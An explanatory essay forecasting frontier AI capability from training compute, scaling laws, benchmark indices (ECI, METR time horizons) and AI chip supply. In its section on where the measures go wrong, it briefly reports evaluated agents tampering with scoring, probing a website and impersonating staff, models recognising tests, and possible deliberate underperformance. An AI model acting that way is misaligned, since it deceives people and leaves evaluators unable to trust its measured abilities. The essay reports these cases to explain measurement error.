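# Will frontier AI keep improving? Forecasting from chips, data and systems engineering

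## The question and the quantities behind it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers train one by running a vast number of arithmetic operations over large amounts of text and other data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in its 2024 report on whether scaling could continue to 2030 that the amount of arithmetic was growing about fourfold a year. By comparison, mobile phone adoption doubled each year at its fastest. Many forecasts of AI capability therefore start from the inputs to training: chips, data, and systems engineering, which is the work of getting many thousands of chips to train one model efficiently.

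"Will frontier AI keep improving?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the best models will get better at all, which might require only a little growth in any one input. The second is whether they will improve at the recent pace, which is much harder because a constant pace requires inputs that multiply every year. The third is whether the other inputs could sustain the trend if one stalled, for example because the supply of good text ran out. A forecaster can be close to certain of some improvement and still have little idea about the pace.

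### Where chips, data and engineering enter

A language model is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, the parameters, determine its output. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) splits development into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes training on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it according to how the attempts score. Running the finished model is called inference.

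Pretraining is the most obvious use of chips and raw data. The largest Llama 3 model was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and engineers had to keep thousands of chips working in sync to do it. The Llama Team lists "managing complexity" as a key factor alongside data and scale, meaning the choice of simple designs that stay stable as models grow.

Reinforcement learning needs a different sort of data: tasks whose results a person or a program can score. It also uses chips both to generate the model's attempts (which is inference) and to train on them. If attempts arrive slowly, the training chips sit idle. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that training depends on the supply of completed attempts in this way. Inference for customers requires no new training data, but it competes with training for chips, and engineering that reduces the computation needed for each answer frees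 some of them.

### From chips to training compute

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training a model, and it is a product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. "Chips" means the chips used for this one run; the company may own many more.

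At 40% utilization, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). That is roughly nine times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the Llama Team reported for its largest model.

NVIDIA's product page lists a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, twice the number above. That figure is for calculations that use sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications by zero. Ordinary training doesn't use the shortcut, and without it the peak is half as high, according to NVIDIA's datasheet. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, however, does double the peak.

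The 40% is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Epoch AI reports that the largest Llama 3 run used 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the run achieved about 39% of that. Other runs have achieved much higher or lower percentages. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 56% on a small job with 128 H100s, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady running on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% including warm-up after restarts. Using 56% or 21% instead of 40% would change the worked example's result to 4.8 × 10²⁶ or 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, respectively.

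The identity also limits where sustained growth can come from. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 40% gives at most a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely, because developers would rather restart with better methods. Extending a 100-day run to a year gives a factor of about 3.7. Together these gains come to a factor of about nine, which equals some nineteen months of growth at fourfold a year, and no developer will get all of it. Any further growth has to come from more chips and faster ones.

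### From training compute to error

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. The modern versions go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured error by the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that comes next. They found that loss fell along a smooth power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was the bottleneck, but warned that the curves "must flatten out eventually".

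Kaplan and colleagues explain the standard shortcut for counting compute, too. Processing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, for a total of six. So

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the largest Llama 3 model, 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, matching the reported figure. Some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only part of the network. For these, N counts only the parameters active on each token, as in the compute estimates in *UberWeb* (2026).

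Researchers have disagreed about how a developer should divide a fixed C between N and D. Kaplan and colleagues put most of any increase into size, so that ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it could be. They tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%.

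Their formula for the loss L is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having finitely many parameters, and the third is the added loss from having finitely many tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as parameters and tokens increase. Researchers estimate all five constants from experiments.

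The constants originally published for the Chinchilla scaling law were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 data points from the colours in a published plot and refitted the curve. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the ratio used to train Chinchilla and the results of the 2022 paper's other two methods. The corrected fit gives about 20. One of the original lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early.

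The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Putting 20 tokens per parameter into the formula gives the following, where reducible loss means the part above E:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.314 | 2.131 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.138 | 1.955 |
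| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.061 | 1.878 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.027 | 1.844 |

The models behind the fit had at most about 16 billion parameters, so everything below the first row is extrapolation.

Training on twenty tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least training compute, but this ratio ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Inference takes about 2N FLOP per token, so developers who expect heavy use prefer a smaller model trained on far more data. *UberWeb* lists Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 4,500 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected formula, a model with about 37 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with a tenth of the training compute, but it would have needed more than four times as much compute for every token it produced.

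### Why a steady rise needs exponential growth

Each row of the table has 100 times the compute of the row above and 56% less reducible loss. A tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, whatever the starting point, but the absolute improvement from one row to the next shrinks from 0.18 to 0.08 to 0.03. Loss matters for what it implies about capability, and whether equal multiples of compute produce equal gains in capability is a separate empirical question.

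There is some direct evidence that they do. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay nearly constant and compute varies. On logarithmic axes, the plot of horizon against compute was close to a straight line, which means that each doubling of compute multiplied the horizon by about the same factor. One shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within each model family and benchmark. The line bent slightly at the top, and because they studied only two families, they don't call the evidence decisive.

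Suppose each doubling of compute yields one step of progress. A developer who doubles its compute every year gains one step a year, but one who adds the same number of chips every year waits one year for the first step, two more for the second and four more for the third. Sustaining the pace of progress that comes from fourfold annual growth in compute would take about a thousand times as much compute after five years, unless better methods make up some of the difference.

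### Effective compute, and how the inputs combine

Better methods enter through software progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching a 2012 image classifier took 44 times less compute by 2019. They then multiplied. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, efficiency had grown 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They flagged this as the speculative part of the paper. In general:

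effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base date

If today's methods need a fifth of the compute that the base year's methods needed, the 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP run above is equivalent to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the base year. Hernandez and Brown were right to leave gains in chip utilization out of their efficiency figure, because the training-compute identity already includes utilization.

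The growth rate of efficiency is very uncertain. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that any figure depends on the chosen measure of performance. The gain may also vary with scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical case of an innovation that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two for a tiny model and ten for a huge one. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, looks like a large efficiency gain because it reproduces an existing capability with much less compute, but it doesn't necessarily extend what the best model can do.

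Effective compute is the product of its inputs, so doubling both the number of chips and efficiency quadruples it. The inputs can also substitute for each other, so a developer who gets no new chips can in principle stay on trend by doubling efficiency instead.

Parameters and tokens behave differently because their penalties add, so a larger model does not reduce the penalty from limited data. If we start from the table's trillion-parameter row and hold data at 20 trillion tokens, spending 100 times the compute on size alone lowers the loss only as much as a balanced 22-fold increase would. Even an infinitely large model would only match a balanced increase of about 70-fold. If data stopped growing, the gains from larger models would therefore shrink gradually and eventually stop, unless better data could substitute for more data. The bend in the Llama results may be a small example of this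 effect. Meta trained every model size on the same corpus, and the line straightened when Whitfill and colleagues corrected for that.

Software progress may itself depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured efficiency gain comes from scale-dependent improvements, which are changes in method that help more as training compute grows. A developer who stopped scaling would forgo part of that gain. Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming that researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, which need chips. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. As they acknowledge, this result depends heavily on the assumption about experiments, and it fails if research labour, human or automated, can replace them.

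In its essay, Epoch AI observes that capability rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data was probably the reason. This counts against tying progress closely to the size of training runs, but it needn't contradict Whitfill and colleagues, whose compute figure includes experiments as well as final runs. If a developer holds the final run steady and uses new chips for experiments, its methods will keep improving. A stall in the total supply of chips would be a much harder test of whether progress can continue, because it would limit experiments too.

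## Choosing a measure of capability and checking past forecasts against it

To recognise a stall, a forecaster needs a measure that keeps working as models improve. Epoch AI finds that single benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then all score near the top, and the test no longer separates them. Forecasters therefore rely on two longer-lived measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one score per model, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates time horizons.

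### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. Their statistical tool, item response theory, estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together, using whatever overlap exists between the papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index:

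expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. If capability rises from 140 to 150, the score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

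Epoch AI estimates all the C, D and α values at once from the scores alone, without release dates or compute figures, so the method doesn't assume the upward trend. The unit is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI explains that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other things we care about needn't be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

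### How METR fits a time horizon

METR first estimates how long a skilled person takes on each of its tasks, which run from small computer operations to software and machine-learning projects of eight hours or more. Each model then attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. In symbols:

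chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The curve has the same S-shape as in the ECI, with task length in place of difficulty. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed on 65% of eight-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take a little over three hours, and 23% of 64-hour tasks. The model may finish much sooner than a person would.

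### What a slowdown would look like

A slowdown would appear on the ECI as fewer points gained per year and on METR's measure as a longer doubling time. The longer doubling time is easy to miss because the horizon could still reach a new high each year. For example, going from 16 hours to 20 to 24 in successive years would be a severe slowdown.

A slowdown would take a while to notice on either measure. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that held the ECI record in June 2026, is about three points each way. If growth fell from 14 points a year to 7, the frontier would be only 3.5 points below trend after six months, so a forecaster would want about a year of data before concluding that growth had slowed.

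Saturation makes this harder. The formula for ARC-AGI gives an expected score of about 96% for a model at 160 and about 99% for one at 170. Ten points of capability add 47 percentage points to the score in the middle of the curve, but only about four here. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows the effect with a toy model, in which one estimate is 161.6 ± 0.75, while a hypothetical score of 95% gives an estimate of 176 ± 4. Epoch AI also excludes any model with fewer than four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that was too good for most of the tests would get no ECI until someone wrote harder ones.

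### The record to November 2026

Epoch AI publishes the scores behind its trend line. These are some of the record-setting models:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
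| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* adds GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 166.

Progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth was 90% faster after April of that year. Growth in METR's horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October. Both dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first of these, o1, came out in September 2024, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Progress was uneven, with a gain of 15 points in the eight months before o1 and 7 in the eight months after it. But GPT-6 Astra's score implies a gain of about 15 points a year since GPT-5, so as of September 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown.

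METR's doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. Its original dataset, released in March 2025, gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than threefold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks, gave 196 days for the whole period (about 3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May the best models had reached the limit of METR's current tasks, which it warned can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

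Models reached near-perfect scores on the hardest individual tests within months. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, but Fable 5 scored 88% in June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for Astra in September. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games without instructions. The best model scored under 1% at launch in March 2026 and about 30% in July. In September, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test setup.

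Newer models have advanced the frontier again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, claiming in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon measures this reduction in cost.

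The developers reported most of these figures themselves, and the comparisons between companies are rough. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113.

### Where the measures go wrong

Only 31 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the length of the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that errors in task lengths probably inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. One correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0 to 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts Claude Opus 4.6's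 horizon by 40%.

This makes the level very uncertain but affects the growth rate much less. A 30% cut is about half a doubling. If it applied only to the newest models, the 89-day doubling time since 2024 would become 95 days, and a 60% cut would make it 106. The lack of tasks longer than 16 hours is the bigger problem, because we couldn't detect a slowdown or an acceleration beyond that length.

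Cheating is harder to correct for. If an agent finds the answer key or tampers with the scoring program, counting the run as a success overstates its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate it, since the agent might have completed the task without cheating. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which agents under evaluation by another company probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. That was an alignment evaluation, but the same behaviour in a capability test would make the score unreliable. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's safety report records more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that a model could deliberately underperform, which would make its scores too low.

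Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, or publish only flattering results. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, and it reports them whether or not they are flattering. This guards against selective publication much better than against targeted training, which Epoch AI acknowledges can inflate a model's ECI. It sees some evidence that targeted training is more common among developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

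The forum essay *General capability* makes a subtler version of the objection. Benchmark writers choose tests in response to what current models can do, and the essay gives the 2024 acceleration as an example of a trend that this could distort. The usual reply is that METR's horizons also started growing faster, but this only partly answers the objection, because both measures rely on tasks that a program can score. Those tasks suit reinforcement learning, so the acceleration may have been smaller for work that is harder to grade. The ECI also combines all capabilities into one score, which hides differences between fields. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds that some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty scale fits both. This is a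 good reason not to mark a "human level" on the index, but it matters less when comparing a model with its successor.

Test makers also change the tests. Epoch AI replaced FrontierMath with a corrected version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Those errors explain little of the leap on Tier 4. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, and right answers to the flawed problems were always marked wrong, a score of 10% should have been about 17%, still far below 88%. On ARC-AGI-3 the setup matters far more. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard setup, which produced the 62.7%, wiped it after every move. Both results are real, but only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores. Even a full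 score has limited meaning. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, told Live Science, in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that closed puzzle environments don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has a more basic complaint about METR's headline number, which is that nobody can depend on a system that fails half the time. He has a point, because on the curve above, with h at 16 hours and β at 0.6, the tasks that the model completes 99% of the time are just under five minutes long.

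The standard reply to Marcus's objection is that a stricter threshold lowers the horizon without changing its growth rate, so dependable automation would arrive later but the trend would still hold. If the curve keeps its shape, every horizon doubles at the same speed, and the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours about 7.7 doublings later, or roughly two and a half years later if the doubling time is four months. The weak part of this reply is the assumption that the curve keeps its shape. Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argue that its steepness has been drifting towards that of human test-takers, although the data are noisy. METR also can't check a 99% horizon with so few tasks, since a handful of faulty ones would dominate the result. It does publish an 80% horizon, which is the better number for anyone who cares about dependability.

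For its report of 17 November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models more directly, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, by giving them real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. So the index can keep rising for some time without any model becoming an adequate colleague. A forecast of the ECI covers only test performance, and linking it to useful work requires separate evidence.

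### Checking earlier forecasts

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Many readers concluded that progress had stalled.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. The reports were right that a bigger pretraining run was no longer the quickest way to a better model. But it was a mistake to treat trouble with pretraining as a sign that overall progress was stalling, since the best ECI score has risen 23 points since o1. Even among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by about 10 points between April 2024 and February 2025, compared with less than 2 in the preceding thirteen months, though the error bars on the early models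 are wide.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a more careful claim at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, when he said that pretraining as we know it would end because there is only one internet and its text is finite. He suggested that agents, synthetic data and more computation when answering might come next. The later success of reasoning models supported the last suggestion. His claim about pretraining is much harder to grade because he gave no date. OpenAI still lists pretraining among the investments behind GPT-6 Astra, so it hadn't ended by September 2026. A forecaster can learn something about mechanisms from a talk like this, but can't derive a growth rate from it.

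*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by mid-2025. The best agents scored about 75%. When Kokotajlo's group graded its 2025 predictions in early 2026, it found that the quantitative measures had moved at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. That is a decent record for such an aggressive forecast, but the error is large enough to matter. At 65% of the pace, a change that the scenario places two years out would take about three.

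Expert panels, by contrast, have tended to underestimate progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier questions about subjects such as elections and wars) expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median domain expert expected it in 2030. An AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' record evidently didn't help much here.

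Extrapolating from recent data doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* checks a prediction about how well models do when they answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters had expected this time horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra, released in September 2026, is 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is uncertain because the test suite was close to saturation, but even the low end of their wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

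Extrapolating the ECI would also have given a poor forecast if the index had existed in April 2024. Scores were then rising by about 7 points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-4 Turbo gives about 145 for September 2026, but the actual figure was 166. The forecast would have been too low by nearly three years of progress at the earlier rate.

### The extrapolation to start from

The starting point should be the ECI trend since September 2024, because it draws on many models and the index still includes tests hard enough to measure new ones. At 14 points a year, the ECI would rise from 166 in September 2026 to 180 in September 2027.

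The low end uses the pace before April 2024, about 7 points a year, which gives 173. The high end uses METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, which converts to about 20 points a year at five points per doubling and gives 186. The conversion is crude, and Epoch AI offered it only as a description of the relationship when the index launched. Still, the two measures agree fairly well. In terms of time horizons, the range is equivalent to growth of between a little under threefold and about sixteenfold in a year, with sevenfold in the middle. A forum essay also called *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

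The index covers about four and a half years and shows one clear change of pace, which suggests roughly a one-in-five chance of another in any given year. It therefore seems reasonable to put the probability that the index will be between 173 and 186 in September 2027 at about 80%, though this is a judgement and one change of pace is very little evidence. The range should widen quickly for later dates. The main reason to expect slower growth is limits to compute, and the main reason to expect faster growth is AI systems doing more of the research themselves.

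Anyone who scores this forecast should recompute the 2026 figure with the 2027 version of the index, because Epoch AI re-estimates every model's score as new results arrive. It also changed its statistical method in November 2026. Past re-estimates have moved frontier scores by about a point, which is equivalent to a month of progress at the current rate.

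## Estimating how many AI chips will be built and powered

A developer can raise utilization or extend a training run only so far, so continuing the recent trend requires the chip supply to keep multiplying. Only part of the chip shortage has clearly eased. Renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Chips normally lose value as better ones come out, so the higher rent suggests that demand has outrun supply.

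Output of AI chips can double every year and still fall short of what developers want to buy. A forecast of training compute depends on how fast output grows, which is limited by whichever part of the chip is hardest to get.

### How a chip gets made

An AI chip begins as a 12-inch disc of silicon called a wafer. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints circuits on the wafer and cuts it into dies, which perform the arithmetic. The industry calls these dies advanced logic, and TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the logic dies at high speed. TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory stacks in a step called advanced packaging. Its version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

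The package sits on a substrate, a layered board that connects it to the rest of the server. The layers need an insulating film that comes mostly from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. Finally, the server needs a data centre with networking, cooling and a power supply.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's logic about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Most chips that designers sell in early 2027 are therefore in production by late 2026, and buyers need more time after that to install them.

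A chip needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one sets output:

chips per year = the smallest value of (supply of a part ÷ amount needed per chip)

A part's price is a poor guide to whether it will be the scarcest. CNAS notes that in 2021 carmakers left vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. Epoch AI estimates that substrates and other minor parts made up only about 10% of what designers spent on chip components in late 2025, but a shortage of substrate film could still delay every other part.

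Packaging failures waste some of the supply, because the manufacturer has to discard the memory and logic in each failed package. Epoch AI models the success rate of the more mature form of CoWoS at 95 to 99%. The same memory would yield about 4% more chips at 99% than at 95%.

### How the bottleneck moved

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the supply of scarce components goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four large US chip designers. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four used 98 to 99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and the four companies' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. HBM became scarcer over the same period, with the four companies' share of world supply rising from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. That quarterly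 figure depends on guesses about Nvidia's inventories, so the annual figure of 90% is more reliable.

| Component | Spending, 2024 | Spending, 2025 | Four designers' share of 2025 supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | about 90% |
| Advanced packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | about 87% |
| Advanced logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | about 10% |
| Substrates and other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | no estimate |
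| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | |

HBM accounts for almost two-thirds of the increase in spending. The four designers' HBM purchases grew 2.6-fold by value, while the whole market grew only 1.9-fold, from $18 billion to $35 billion. The designers took a larger share of supply, partly because US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying HBM after December 2024. They already buy 90% of HBM, so taking the rest would increase their purchases by at most 11%. Any growth beyond that has to come from new production.

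Advanced logic was easier to get because AI companies could outbid the phone and PC makers that used most of it. CNAS argues that this source of growth is running out, and Epoch AI also expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. The 10% share in the table understates how scarce logic is, because it covers two generations of TSMC's process. Nvidia's new Rubin chips and Google's latest TPUs (its own AI chips) both need the newer one, 3 nm. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used about 380,000 wafers across both generations in 2025, after their use more than doubled in a year. That many wafers would have been about 27% of 2025's 3 nm supply, and another doubling would bring the share to more than half. TSMC has run its 3 nm lines near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly by delaying maintenance.

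### Which part sets output: a worked example

Suppose there is enough packaging and enough HBM this year for exactly 5 million chips, each with 288 GB of memory, like Nvidia's B300. Next year packaging grows by 60% and HBM by 30%, with all other parts plentiful. There is then enough packaging for 8 million chips but enough HBM for only 6.5 million, so output grows by 30% to 6.5 million and almost a fifth of the packaging capacity sits idle.

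A designer could respond by changing the amount of memory in each chip:

| Memory per chip | Chips that HBM allows | Chips that packaging allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 GB | 4.9 million | 8 million | 4.9 million |
| 288 GB | 6.5 million | 8 million | 6.5 million |
| 234 GB | 8 million | 8 million | 8 million |
| 192 GB | 9.75 million | 8 million | 8 million |

Cutting memory per chip by 19%, to 234 GB, would let designers use all the packaging. A deeper cut to 192 GB, the amount in Nvidia's earlier B200, would not raise output further because packaging would be the limit. But if memory per chip rose to 384 GB, output would fall below this year's 5 million even though the supplies of memory and packaging had both grown.

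Designers have been adding memory to each chip, from 141 GB in Nvidia's H200 to more than twice that in the B300. They do this because how fast a chip can move data through its memory largely determines how well it runs a large model. A chip with less memory would therefore do less useful work in many jobs, which would offset some of the gain from building more chips.

The 60% for packaging is close to the growth Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI puts TSMC's packaging capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity rose steadily between those dates, it averaged about 58% more in 2026 than in 2025. The 30% for HBM is only an assumption.

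Computing capacity depends on both the number of chips and the performance of each chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that both grew 1.6-fold a year in the leading systems. If performance per chip keeps growing at that rate, making 60% more chips than the year before would add about 2.6 times as much capacity as the previous year's chips did, and making 30% more would add about 2.1 times as much. Both figures are probably a little high, because faster chips often have larger dies and each need more packaging.

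### New capacity and installed capacity

Epoch AI adds up different chips in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two. This measure is based on theoretical speed and doesn't capture improvements in memory or networking, which can matter more for running models.

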